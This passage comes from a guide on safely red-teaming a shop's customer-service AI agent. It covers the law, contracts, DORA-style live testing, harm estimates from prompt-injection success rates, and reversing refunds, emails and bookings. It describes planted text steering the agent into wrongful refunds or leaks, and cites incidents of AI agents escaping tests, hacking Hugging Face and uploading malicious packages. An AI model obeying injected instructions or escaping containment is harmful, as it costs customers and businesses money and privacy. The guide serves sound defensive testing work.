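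Section 3 covers acts that impair a computer. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorized. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) therefore describes a possible gap in the Act for companies that recklessly or negligently release a system that goes on to hack someone. Closing that gap would increase the legal risk for careless testers.

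Security researchers have campaigned to loosen the Act, which has no general defense for their work. In December 2025, security minister Dan Jarvis said the government was looking at a statutory defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. His statement doesn't protect anyone from prosecution, so testers in the UK should rely on written permission until Parliament enacts a defense.

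Portugal already exempts some public-interest security research under an article that a December 2025 decree added to its cybercrime law. Researchers' only aims must be to find vulnerabilities they didn't create and to improve security by reporting them. They can't seek any reward beyond their normal pay, and must promptly tell the system's owner and the national cybersecurity center what they find. They may do no more than is necessary to find the flaw. The law rules out denial-of-service attacks, phishing and other social engineering, malware, password theft, and deliberate changes to data. Researchers must also delete any data they obtained, no later than ten days after the owner fixes the flaw.

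These conditions suit someone who controls each step. A researcher who persuades the shop's agent to edit a customer's address may have changed data, and it isn't clear whether tricking a model counts as social engineering. The conditions would be even harder for an escaped agent to meet. Claude Mythos 5, for example, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, an act the Portuguese exemption expressly excludes.

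### Personal data, mailboxes and money

A test can create legal duties without anyone breaking into a computer. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach includes the accidental disclosure, loss or alteration of personal data caused by a security failure. If the shop's agent emails one customer's address to another, that is probably a breach, even though testers caused it on purpose.

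The shop must notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It doesn't have to if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, but it must still keep a record. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches, so the shop should check which rule applies on the day of the test.

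Testers who handle customer data for the shop are usually its processors under the GDPR, so they need a written data-processing contract and must report a breach to the shop without undue delay. The law sets no deadline in hours for that report, so the contract should set one. A tester who reads the logs only at the end of a two-week test could find a leak twelve days after the shop should have known about it.

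US states have their own breach laws, with different deadlines and definitions. Many cover only certain kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers or bank details, so an email that reveals a name and a parcel number may have to be reported in Europe but not in the US.

Separate laws protect messages. In the US, federal law restricts intercepting messages in transit, and the Stored Communications Act restricts entering someone's mailbox without authorization. In the UK, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 makes it an offense to intentionally intercept a message without lawful authority, which can include reading one stored in a mailbox. The shop can normally let testers read messages that customers sent to its own support address, but it can't authorize them to enter a customer's private mailbox. Some US states, including California, require everyone in a confidential conversation to consent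 to its recording, so testers should be careful about recording live chats or calls.

Test transactions can also create legal obligations. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, an automated system can form a contract even if no person reviews it. A courier booking made during a test may be binding, and the shop may owe the fee. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's mistaken statement about a refund, so a false promise in a test email could cost the shop money too.

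A refund normally reduces the sales and tax that a shop reports. A test refund has no returned order behind it, so recording it as an ordinary refund will make the shop's sales figures, and perhaps its tax return, wrong. US law requires public companies to keep accurate records of their transactions. The shop's finance staff should therefore get the list of test transactions before the test and enter them in a separate account. The card industry's security standard also restricts the use of live card numbers in test environments, so copying real payment data into a test system can violate the standard before the agent does anything.

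### How contracts divide the liability

The shop, the security company and the company that provides the test environment can agree on who pays when something goes wrong. They usually do this with an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's losses from certain events. The carrier can still sue any of them, and an indemnity can't transfer criminal guilt.

Each party should answer for what it controls. The shop can promise that it owns the listed systems and has obtained the other consents. The tester can promise to stay within the scope and stop when required. The environment provider can promise that the agent has no connection to unlisted addresses. The tests with Irregular show why the contract should name who is responsible for that last promise. If the developer and the environment provider each assume the other has checked the connection, a clause requiring "a secure environment"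 won't make it clear who failed.

A liability cap can make an indemnity almost worthless. Suppose the security company charges $30,000 and limits its liability to its fee. Its agent causes $400,000 in losses, and the carrier recovers the full amount from the shop. The shop gets $30,000 back and pays the other $370,000 itself. The shop could ask for a higher cap on data breaches and access to third-party systems, but the security company will reasonably want to exclude losses caused by wrong information from the shop.

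The contract with the model provider may instead put the risk on the business using the agent. Dickinson Wright describes updated commercial terms from one of the biggest builders of AI agents that make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A business that accepts such terms and then promises its tester full protection could have to pay for faults in a model it didn't build and can't inspect.

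Insurance may not cover this kind of event. A cyber policy may pay for the shop's own breach but not for damage at the carrier, and a professional liability policy may exclude losses the tester is liable for only because of a contract. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The parties should describe the test to their insurers and ask for written confirmation that the policy covers an agent acting outside its scope.

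Good records can support both an insurance claim and a legal defense. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce a model's safeguards in advance, including the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved it. These records can show that the company took the danger seriously, but they can also show that it knew about the danger. If nobody acted on a recorded warning, that record would help the insurer more than the tester.

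Notice clauses matter because the party that causes an incident often holds most of the evidence, as Anthropic did. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler recommends that companies ask whether their agreements with model providers, evaluation vendors and sandbox platforms require notice when an incident starts in a vendor's environment and reaches their own systems. The requirement should apply even if the affected company has no contract with that vendor.

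For the shop, the contract could require the tester and the environment provider to report any unauthorized access within four hours of noticing it, and to preserve the logs. It should also specify who calls the carrier, because otherwise each party may wait for another to admit fault. That party should call without waiting to settle who is to blame, since the carrier needs to change the stolen password immediately.

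## When may a test run in production, and within what limits?

Once the shop has its consents and contracts, it still has to choose whether to attack the live agent or a substitute. It should test in production, the system that serves real customers, only if it has a question it can't answer any other way. Even then, it should set limits that would keep the damage tolerable if every attack succeeded.

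### Why test in production at all?

A copy contains only what its builders remembered to copy. The shop's documents may list a limit of $200 per refund for its refund key, when someone raised the limit at the payment provider before Christmas and forgot to lower it. Customers' messages may reach the live agent through a translation service that the copy doesn't have. If an employee approves unusual refunds, the copy won't show whether that person reads the requests before approving them.

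Weaknesses often lie in these connections. Elad Meged's attacks on coding agents, for example, relied on flaws in the software around the model. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs live tests at banks and other financial firms, gives a similar reason for them. Conventional penetration tests often examine one system in isolation, so they miss how an attacker might combine weaknesses in a firm's staff, procedures and technology.

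The argument against testing in production is that mistakes can harm outsiders, and every repeated attempt can add to the harm. A test adds danger even though anyone can already write to the shop's agent, because a small shop may otherwise go months without meeting a skilled attacker. A skilled tester will send hundreds of messages in a few days and repeat whatever works.

### Five stages, from recorded calls to live accounts

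The shop can avoid most of the risk by testing first where tool calls have no effect and moving closer to real customers only while questions remain unanswered.

Testers first record the agent's tool calls without carrying them out, so a successful attack leaves only a log entry. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind scored attacks by comparing the model's next tool call with the one the attacker wanted, which doesn't require executing the call. The same comparison would have been enough to show that Palo Alto Networks' prompt could make a financial assistant request a $900 withdrawal.

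Testers can make thousands of attempts this way and measure how often each attack works. They won't learn whether the shop's other software would have rejected the call, and they may miss attacks whose second step depends on the result of the first. Before moving on, they should have a short list of attacks that work repeatedly. They should also check with the payment provider and the carrier that no call got past the recorder.

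In a copy of the system, the agent's calls take effect on invented customers and orders. Testers can follow an attack through every step, break things and rebuild them, but they can't see the live system's actual permissions or the habits of its staff.

Using invented material in a test may also change how often attacks succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 4.82% of attacks succeeded in tool-use scenarios and 2.51% in coding scenarios, which drew on real agent transcripts. The paper suggests that the transcripts may have resembled the models' safety training, though the two settings also differ in other ways.

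The team should test in production only when it can write down a question that testing on a copy of the system can't answer, such as "Does the live refund key reject amounts above $200?" It should also know every effect of the attack beforehand, because an unexpected one could reach a customer.

A vendor's test mode shows whether its software would accept what the agent sends, without moving money or sending a driver. It usually leaves out fraud checks and human dispatchers, and a test key may have different permissions from the live one.

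Running some tools in test mode while others are live is a particular danger. If the refund tool is in test mode but the email tool is live, the agent may tell a real customer that a refund is on its way when none has been issued. Before moving to the next stage, the team should confirm the mode of every tool and get each supplier's agreement.

With **test accounts inside production**, the live agent uses its real permissions, but the testers control the customer accounts. If the payment provider has agreed to live refunds, the shop can find out what the refund key actually allows. It can also find out whether the employee who approves refunds notices anything odd. However, new accounts have no order history, and staff may recognize them as test accounts.

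The live agent may also be able to open other customers' records. A planted instruction to refund the last ten orders could refund ten customers who aren't part of the test, so software outside the model has to confine the test to the listed accounts. The team should move to the next stage only if its tests have affected nothing outside those accounts, it has halted a run, and its remaining question depends on a real customer's history.

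The last stage uses live accounts whose owners have agreed to take part, such as employees who are also customers. Testers can use it to confirm that a known attack works on an account with years of orders. They can't use it to measure a success rate, because after five failed attempts the true rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Most shops will never need this stage. After a fix or a change of model, testers should go back to recorded calls.

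### How European finance regulates live tests

Article 26 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), published on EUR-Lex, requires selected financial firms to test, at least every three years, the live production systems behind their critical or important functions. These tests are called threat-led penetration testing because the testers imitate attackers who pose a genuine threat. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, notifies the firms that must do them, according to its page *DORA*.

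The European Commission's regulation sets the technical standards. It follows TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red-teaming), an older framework from Europe's central banks. Firms may still use TIBER-EU where it is consistent with the new rules. The Commission acknowledges that live tests can crash systems and lose, change or disclose data, so it limits them to firms for which they are justified. The requirement normally covers the largest banks, for example, and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years.

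A small control team inside the firm manages the test under a named lead. The staff who defend the firm's systems don't know about it, so they react as they would to a real attack. The firm's management body and a public authority approve the scope. The control team and the authority then approve an attack plan, which lists the permitted and forbidden techniques. The lead and the authority's test managers must approve any later change. The active phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers report at least weekly.

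The lead can suspend the test in exceptional circumstances that threaten data, assets or important services, including those of the firm's technology suppliers. If the test can't otherwise continue, the attackers and defenders may carry on together in a limited exercise with the authority's agreement. If staff detect the attack and escalate their response, the control team contains the escalation where necessary.

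Afterwards, testers have to:

- securely delete the passwords and keys they captured, and tell the firm which accounts they compromised
- shut down the channels they used to control compromised machines
- remove malware and backdoors, which are hidden ways back into a system
- have procedures for restoring backups that may contain their tools.

The restoration list also includes "scope and date kill switches". The regulation doesn't define them, but they presumably disable the testers' tools outside the agreed targets and dates. Before the test begins, the control team must also assess the risk of incomplete restoration.

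Article 27 of DORA requires testers to have professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. Article 26 lets several firms share a test of a common technology supplier when separate tests could harm the supplier's other customers. The firms remain fully responsible for the shared test's impact.

### Which of these rules suit agents?

DORA doesn't apply to the shop, and neither its testing articles nor the technical standards mention AI agents. A test could still cover a bank's agent if the agent supports a critical function.

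The shop can copy several rules almost unchanged. It should name one person who can stop the test without asking anyone. Since no public authority will review the plan, someone who neither runs the agent nor sells the test should approve it. The shop could also join other retailers in a single test of the carrier's booking interface, so the carrier doesn't have to handle false bookings from each of them.

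The rule on backups matters even more for an agent, because a backup will preserve any instruction that testers plant in a customer record. If the shop restores that backup months later, the agent could read the instruction and follow it.

Security tests in European finance also allow "leg-ups", which can reduce the number of live attempts. When testers get stuck, the control team can give them help, such as access to an internal system, so they can test the next part of the attack. For example, if testers have already shown in a copy of the system that the agent can be made to request a wrongful refund, they don't need another 200 attempts on the live agent to test the approval step. The control team can use a test account to put one prepared request into the live approval queue and see what the employee does.

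Other rules fit agents badly. A weekly report would arrive long after an agent had sent its emails, so the team needs to see each tool call as it happens. A 12-week minimum gives human attackers time to work quietly through a bank, but for the shop it would mostly add time for something to go wrong. The lead can suspend the test in "exceptional circumstances", but an agent may do damage before the lead can decide whether they apply.

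The shop may keep the test secret from the employee who approves refunds, but it must tell the carrier's dispatch manager, who has to be able to cancel a booking quickly.

The standards also do not limit the number of attempts or the amount of money a test may move. Testers of an agent need both limits because they repeat their attacks.

### How much harm should the shop expect?

If testers make N attempts, each with a probability p of causing an unwanted effect, they should expect Np effects, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 200 attempts at 5%, the shop should expect 10 wrongful refunds, or $2,000 at $200 each, and the chance of at least one is 99.996%. About 4% of such tests would produce 16 or more refunds, costing at least $3,200.

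The shop usually runs a test because it doesn't know p, so it shouldn't base its limits on a guess about p. If software caps each refund at $1 and allows only one per attempt, 200 attempts can't pay out more than $200, even if they all succeed. Without the $1 cap, the worst case is $40,000. If an agent can retry after an error and issue several refunds in one attempt, neither figure holds, so the shop also needs a cap on total refunds.

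The same formula shows why testers should look for weaknesses before testing in production. When every successful attack takes effect, the chance of finding a weakness equals the chance of causing the harm. If p is 0.5%, testers who want to keep the chance of a wrongful refund below 5% can make only ten attempts, and those ten will miss the weakness about 95% of the time. If testers record the calls instead of executing them, an attack can succeed without paying anyone.

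The expected number, Np, is correct as long as p is the average rate across all attempts. The formula for the chance of at least one effect also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. Sending the same message repeatedly can break the second assumption. If 5% of attack messages always work and the rest never do, a tester who picks one at random and sends it 200 times still has an expected total of 10 refunds, but there is a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance of 200, which would cost $40,000. The shop can limit that loss by capping the total rather than relying on the average.

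*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports a test of this assumption on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Repeated attempts were close to independent, with an estimated chance of more than 99% that at least one of ten would succeed. If the attacker sent the same prompt each time, the estimate fell to 93.6%. The experiment doesn't show how stronger models behave.

Success rates can also jump during a test. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, but for some models they began to rise faster, possibly because participants had found a reusable strategy. When the researchers took attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models and reran them on the same models, at least half worked again. If half the reruns work, 20 reruns would cause as many refunds as 200 exploratory attempts with a 5% success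 rate. Testers should therefore move an attack back to recorded calls as soon as it works.

### Which success rate should the shop use?

Gray Swan, a security company, and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public competition between 8 March and 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, and more than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. The average success rate was 12.7%, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. The agents' tools were simulated, so nobody lost money or received a false message.

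The 12.7% average doesn't match the total counts, since 62,000 out of 1.8 million is 3.4%. The paper defines its success rate per user session, and a session can probably include several attempts. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a chart from the paper that puts individual models between 1.5% and 6.7%, so the 12.7% average must use a different basis. Multiplying a per-session rate by a number of messages could overestimate the harm several times over.

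Dziemian and colleagues report on a newer competition, also on Gray Swan's platform, in which 8,648 of 271,588 attempts against 13 models succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *INFUSE*, a benchmark published in October 2026, an AI judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as successful on average, while a simpler automatic check counted 15.4%.

The table applies these rates to 200 attempts on the shop's agent. For the 2025 competition, it treats each session as one attempt.

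| Measured rate | Expected refunds | Cost at $200 each | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, most resistant model in Dziemian and colleagues | 1 | $200 | 63% |
| 5.7%, direct attacks in the 2025 competition | 11.4 | $2,280 | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5%, least resistant model in Dziemian and colleagues | 17 | $3,400 | Over 99.9% |
| 19.6%, average in *INFUSE* | 39.2 | $7,840 | Over 99.9% |
| 27.1%, indirect attacks in the 2025 competition | 54.2 | $10,840 | Over 99.9% |

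Even a success rate measured in the right unit can understate the harm. Most scenarios in the newer competition counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official attack success rate. A refund costs the shop the same whether or not the agent mentions it, so the higher figure is better for estimating losses.

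However, the participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Outsiders rarely know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that have only one turn to work. The shop's own testers may well have the same information as the participants, so the competition is a better guide to a test than to everyday attacks.

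Gray Swan's competition was still holding rounds in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Current models resist known attacks much better than earlier ones did. Kurakin and colleagues say that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the competition now work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But they also built an attacker from a swarm of AI agents that share notes and improve one another's attempts. Its attacks still worked on the models they tested, and stronger attackers did better against every target.

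The chance that an attempt succeeds, p, depends on the attacker as well as the agent. A shop that uses a 0.5% success rate from a competition and then hires a vendor with a swarm could misjudge p by a wide margin. The shop can use published rates to decide how many staff should watch the test, but it should set its financial limits as if every attempt will succeed.

### Setting limits without spoiling the result

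Every limit makes the test less like a real attack. The team should record what the agent tried to do before a limit blocked it. Otherwise, the team may conclude that the agent resisted an attack when the limit stopped it.

A **recipient** limit restricts email to listed mailboxes. If planted text gets the agent to send a customer's details to an attacker's address, the software will block the message, but the testers should still count this as a successful attack on the agent. They should make the test addresses look ordinary so that the model doesn't recognize the test.

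A low limit on amounts can make a test exaggerate the danger, because a $1 refund may pass without review when a $200 refund would need an employee's approval. It can also make the test understate the danger. If the agent's instructions say it can refund only $1, it may reject a $200 request it would normally grant. Testers can keep the usual $200 limit for recorded calls and use the $1 cap only to check that an approved payment goes through.

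The model may also treat a small refund as harmless. Kurakin and colleagues used harmless tool calls as the attacker's goals because a model can be vulnerable to injection and still refuse a dangerous action. The shop could do the same in production by planting text that tells the agent to look up the shop's opening hours when nobody asked. If this worked, it would show that planted text can control the agent, but not that it can obtain $200.

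A limit on the **rate** of attempts gives people time to notice a problem. At one attempt every five minutes, 200 attempts take nearly 17 hours. But this limit would hide a weakness that appears only when two refund requests arrive together, and it would slow a swarm so much that the team might underestimate it. Testers should run those attacks in a copy of the production system, where they can send requests as quickly as they like.

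Limits on **hours** involve a similar compromise. The shop's staff and the carrier can respond quickly during the day, but a daytime test won't show what happens at night, when one tired employee may approve every refund. AWS instead requires load tests on its contact-center product to run overnight. If the shop needs to test the night shift, it should bring in extra people to watch.

A limit on the **number of runs** restricts both the harm and what the testers can learn. If the team checks each result before starting the next attempt, the shop can also stop at the first success and lose only one refund. But dividing that one success by the number of attempts would, on average, overestimate the success rate. If the true rate is 5%, the estimate would average about 16%, because early successes produce very high estimates. The team should therefore use the production test to report only that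 the attack worked, and take its success rate from the recorded calls.

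## How should testers handle actions that cannot be undone?

Limits on money and messages keep a test's losses small, but they don't help someone who receives an email that should not have been sent. Before a test, the shop should identify which of the agent's actions it can undo and arrange to stop the others before they take effect.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

An effect is reversible if the shop can undo it exactly. For example, staff can delete a false order note that nobody has read. An effect is compensable if the shop can only offset it with a second action. If the agent issues a wrong refund, the customer can pay the money back, but both payments stay on their statement and the payment provider may keep a fee. An effect is irreversible if the shop can neither undo nor offset it, as when the agent tells one customer where another lives.

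The same action can fall into different classes depending on the tool. For example, one tool moves a deleted file to a recycle bin, while another erases it permanently. An action's class can also change over time. A carrier may cancel a booking for free in the first ten minutes and charge a fee after it assigns a driver, but the booking can't be cancelled once the driver has made the journey.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on who has seen its effect. A false address is easy to correct until the warehouse prints a label with it. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) describe a similar case in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, where an agent withdraws an offer after the supplier has acted on it. The withdrawal succeeds but doesn't reverse what the supplier did. They conclude that the only general protection is to control who can see an effect before it is final.

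Testers should classify each action by whether they will notice it in time to undo it. If a carrier allows free cancellation for ten minutes but the team checks bookings every half hour, the team can't count on canceling for free.

### What the labels on tools leave out

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Since March 2025, it has let tool makers attach four yes-or-no labels that describe a tool's side effects. A post on the project's blog explains what each label means and what software should assume when the label is missing (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

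| Label | What it describes | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | No |
| destructiveHint | Whether its changes can destroy something, instead of only adding to it | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Whether repeating the same call is safe | No |
| openWorldHint | Whether the tool deals with outside parties or systems | Yes |

None of these labels shows whether an effect can be reversed. An honest tool maker could label the shop's email tool as non-destructive because sending an email destroys nothing, even though nobody can take the email back. A tool that moves files to a recycle bin might count as destructive but be easy to reverse. MCP Blog (2026), an unofficial site, describes a proposed "reversibleHint" that would mark whether an effect is reversible.

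The labels can also be wrong. A tool maker can label a tool as read-only even though it deletes files, so the standard requires software to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted source. Errors can be accidental too. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) notes that a tool's description may not match its code because developers changed the code without updating the description.

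A missing warning means little, because many tool makers don't use the labels. Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools in July 2026 without running any of them. About 74% had at least one label, but one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four labels on each. Of the remaining tools, 47% had no labels. Only 3.1% of all the tools were labeled destructive.

Testers can check the labels in a copy of the system. They record the state of the service, make one call, and compare the state before and after, including the supplier's own log. To check whether repeating a call is safe, they can, for example, send the same refund request twice and look for two refunds. Until they have done this, they should assume the tool's effects are irreversible.

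### Two places to stop a call

A hold point is a place in the path of a tool call where software records the action and stops it before it takes effect. For the shop's refund tool, one useful hold point is in the shop's own software, before the request reaches the payment provider. The other is at the provider, after it checks whether to allow the refund but before it moves the money.

The shop can build the earlier hold point on its own. Stopping requests there gives good evidence that a planted message can make the agent request a wrongful refund, but it can exaggerate the danger because the provider never gets the chance to reject the request. Suppose an attack produces 12 refund requests, and the provider would have rejected nine because the shop had already refunded those orders. Testers who stop the requests early would see 12 successes, although only three would have cost the shop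 money. They should report 12 wrongful refund requests and say they don't know how many the provider would have paid.

The later hold point solves this problem, but only if the provider offers it. One form is a dry run, in which a service checks a request without carrying it out. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that AWS and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, already offer dry runs. Trofimov and Novikov describe another form, a provisional hold that expires unless someone confirms it. A carrier could reserve a collection slot this way without sending a driver.

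Like a vendor's test mode, a dry run may leave out fraud checks, so the shop should ask which checks it includes.

| Method | What a success shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hold before the service's check | The agent requests the harmful action | Whether the service would allow it |
| Hold after the service's check | The service would also allow the request | Whether later checks or people would stop it |
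| Live action on a test account | The action takes effect | Whether it would work on a real customer's account |

At either hold point, the agent must still receive a realistic reply for the attack to continue. If that reply confirms a refund, testers should also hold the agent's emails.

Holding every outgoing action until the end of a task can also reveal attacks that no single call would. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. In the paper's main example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them, and prepares a chat message from the summary. Each step looks routine, but together they could leak the key. Cordon keeps the message in an outbox, traces where its contents came from, and then decides whether to release it.

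The researchers tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each led to a forbidden action. An unprotected agent carried out all 45 actions. Defenses based on existing methods stopped 14 in advance, noticed five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The result is strong, but the researchers designed the tasks themselves around the kind of risk Cordon looks for. Cordon also can't hold actions by tools that bypass it.

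Testers still need a live action to check anything beyond the last hold point, such as whether the carrier's cancellation really works. One action on a test account is usually enough, but testers should first make sure that they can reverse it or accept the cost of offsetting it.

### Email

The shop's software can hold each email for 30 minutes before passing it to the email provider, which gives testers time to delete a bad one. The "undo" button in some email programs works similarly, waiting a few seconds before sending. Once the delay ends, as Patil and colleagues note, nobody can unsend the email. Some office email systems can recall a delivered message, but generally only within the same organization.

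The delay works only if someone reads the messages in time. During a test, the software should therefore delete any message that nobody has approved by the end of the delay. If it sends unreviewed messages instead, a harmful email could go out while the tester is away.

Once a message has been delivered, the shop can correct or honor a false promise of a refund, but it can't take back another customer's address. Testers should use invented details, so that even a message delivered by accident reveals nothing about a real person.

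The fixed list of test mailboxes prevents most accidents, but the mailboxes need preparation too. A forwarding rule could send the agent's message to someone who hasn't agreed to receive it, and an automatic reply could give the agent new text to act on. Some security programs check incoming emails by opening their links, so a link that cancels an order when opened could cancel it before a tester reads the message. The shop's software should also check the CC and BCC fields, because an attacker can hide an outside address there.

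### Money

A card payment usually happens in stages. First the customer's bank authorizes it, which reserves the money. The shop then captures the payment by requesting the reserved money, and the banks settle it by moving the funds. Before capture, the shop can void the authorization and no money moves, although the customer may be unable to spend the reserved amount for several days. After settlement, the shop can only offset the payment with a refund.

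This helps when testing an agent that takes payments, because testers can stop after the authorization and void it. It helps less with the shop's agent, which pays money out. A payment provider may let the shop cancel a pending refund, but once it has gone through, the shop needs the customer to pay again.

If the provider has approved a live test, testers can buy something with their own card and let the agent refund it. They should wait until the purchase settles, because some providers turn an early refund into a void, which would show only that the agent can cancel a payment, not that it can send money out. When the test works as intended, the testers get their money back and the shop loses little more than the fees.

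The chance of recovering money from someone else depends on how the agent sent it:

- **US bank transfers through the ACH network.** The sender can reverse certain errors, such as a duplicate or a wrong amount, generally within five banking days. The reversal may fail if the recipient has emptied the account.
- **Wire transfers.** The sending bank can request a recall, but it usually needs the recipient's consent once the money has arrived.
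- **Instant payments and cryptocurrency.** Testers should treat these as final.

Testers should treat any transfer to an account they don't control as irreversible, because a payment they caused on purpose may not count as an error under a bank's rules.

A lost reply can also lead to a wrong payment. Suppose the shop requests a refund and the connection fails before the provider answers. Trofimov and Novikov identify three mistakes software can make at this point. It can send the request again and pay twice, assume the refund worked when it didn't, or try to reverse a refund that never happened. Testers cleaning up in a hurry could easily make the third mistake and charge a customer for a refund the customer never received.

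The remedy is to ask the provider for the refund's status before doing anything else. Some providers also accept an idempotency key, a unique reference attached to each request. If the shop repeats the request with the same key, the provider recognizes the repeat and doesn't issue a second refund.

### Customer records

Suppose the agent makes 40 test edits to the shop's customer database, and customers and staff make 3,000 genuine changes before anyone cleans up. Restoring a snapshot from before the test would undo the 40 edits but also erase the 3,000 genuine changes, including new addresses for parcels that are about to leave.

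Compensating edits do much less damage. Testers record the old and new values each time the agent changes something, and later put the old value back. They should first check that the field still contains the value from the test, because the customer may have corrected their own address in the meantime. If the log is incomplete, the shop can restore the snapshot to a separate database and look up the old values there.

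Undoing a change is harder when several agents or employees change the same records. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's work may then require coordination with the others. For example, if a second agent used the false address to calculate a delivery charge, restoring the address won't correct the charge.

Patil and colleagues describe two ways to undo an agent's changes to a database. In the first, a language model writes an operation that should reverse the change, and the system tries the change and its reversal on a small copy of the database. Other users can keep working, but the model may write the wrong reversal. In the second, the database keeps the change provisional until someone approves it or rolls it back. This guarantees an exact undo, but other users may have to wait, so it suits a test copy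 better than the live database of an online shop.

Testers also have to check that a restore worked. In 15 trials, Chen and colleagues let an agent make a mistake, undid it, and checked whether the task could continue. With the ordinary restore command in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, a median of 73 differences remained and the task couldn't continue in any trial. When they added a clean-up command, the task could continue in 12 of the 15 trials. The other three failed because Git hadn't restored the files' permissions. With Cordon, which had kept the agent's changes separate from the real files, the task could continue in all 15.

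These trials involved files, but the same thing can happen to customer records. After a customer's address is restored, the search index, the marketing list and the "last changed" date may still reflect the test.

### Courier bookings

The shop can cancel a booking only on the carrier's terms. Before the first attack, it should find out the cancellation deadline and fee, and cancel one harmless booking to check that the process works. Someone at the carrier should confirm that the job has disappeared from the driver's list, because a successful reply from the cancellation tool isn't enough proof.

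An agent that makes several bookings at once can leave the shop with one it can't cancel. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with €1,500 for a trip books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget, so the agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight. The same could happen to the shop if a planted message makes its agent book two couriers and only one booking can be cancelled.

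Canceling a booking also doesn't delete the information in it. By then, the carrier may have sent the name, address and phone number to the driver's phone, a subcontractor and a tracking service that texts the recipient. Each may keep backups. The shop should ask in advance where the details go and how long each company keeps them, and have the carrier switch off notifications for test bookings. Even if every company deletes its copies, someone who got a text may already have stayed home to wait for the parcel.

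If the carrier offers provisional reservations, testers can use one to show that the carrier would accept the agent's request. The reservation then expires without a driver setting out. Testers should still invent the details and use an address that belongs to the shop, because the carrier may copy these from a reservation too.

### Sagas and undo systems

Database researchers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. This is hard to guarantee for a long task involving several companies, because one company can't keep its records locked while another decides. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a task into smaller transactions, together called a saga. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that each transaction comes with a compensating operation that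 can undo its effects.

If a saga has steps T₁, T₂ and T₃ with compensations C₁, C₂ and C₃, and T₃ fails without having any effect, the system runs:

T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Suppose the shop's agent marks an order as returned, issues a refund, and then fails to book a courier. The shop would recover the refund before removing the returned status from the order. The method works only if every completed step has a working compensation. Outsiders can also see the intermediate results, so a customer could spend the refund before the shop asks for it back.

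GoEX was an early proposal to apply these ideas to language models. Patil and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will perform it, so they suggest letting the model act and having a person check the result. This requires a way to undo the action, or "damage confinement", which limits the harm when no undo exists. For example, a user could let an agent read email but not send it.

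In GoEX, a developer can supply the undo for each action, or a language model can write one. The system records whether the undo worked, so a model that gets it wrong should do so only once. That may be acceptable for a chat message, but one failed undo of a refund leaves the shop without its money. The paper describes a design and doesn't report how often the undo worked. GoEX also chooses an agent's credentials by looking for the name of a service in the user's request. This would be a weak defense for the shop, because an attacker writing as a customer can name any service.

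Later systems plan the undo more carefully. According to *POLAR* (2026), the 2025 system SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse if the task fails. STRATUS, from 2026, keeps a list of completed actions and has a separate agent undo them if a measure of severity gets worse. *POLAR* objects that people can inspect either system's rollback only after it has happened. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a task becomes final only if its result meets all the required conditions. Otherwise the system must roll back or compensate for everything the agent did.

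Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) compare several of these methods on email in *Atomix*. Their own system, also called Atomix, carries out reversible actions immediately but holds irreversible ones until the whole task has succeeded. They ran 500 trials in which a fault, such as a failed tool or out-of-date information, meant the agent's email should not be sent.

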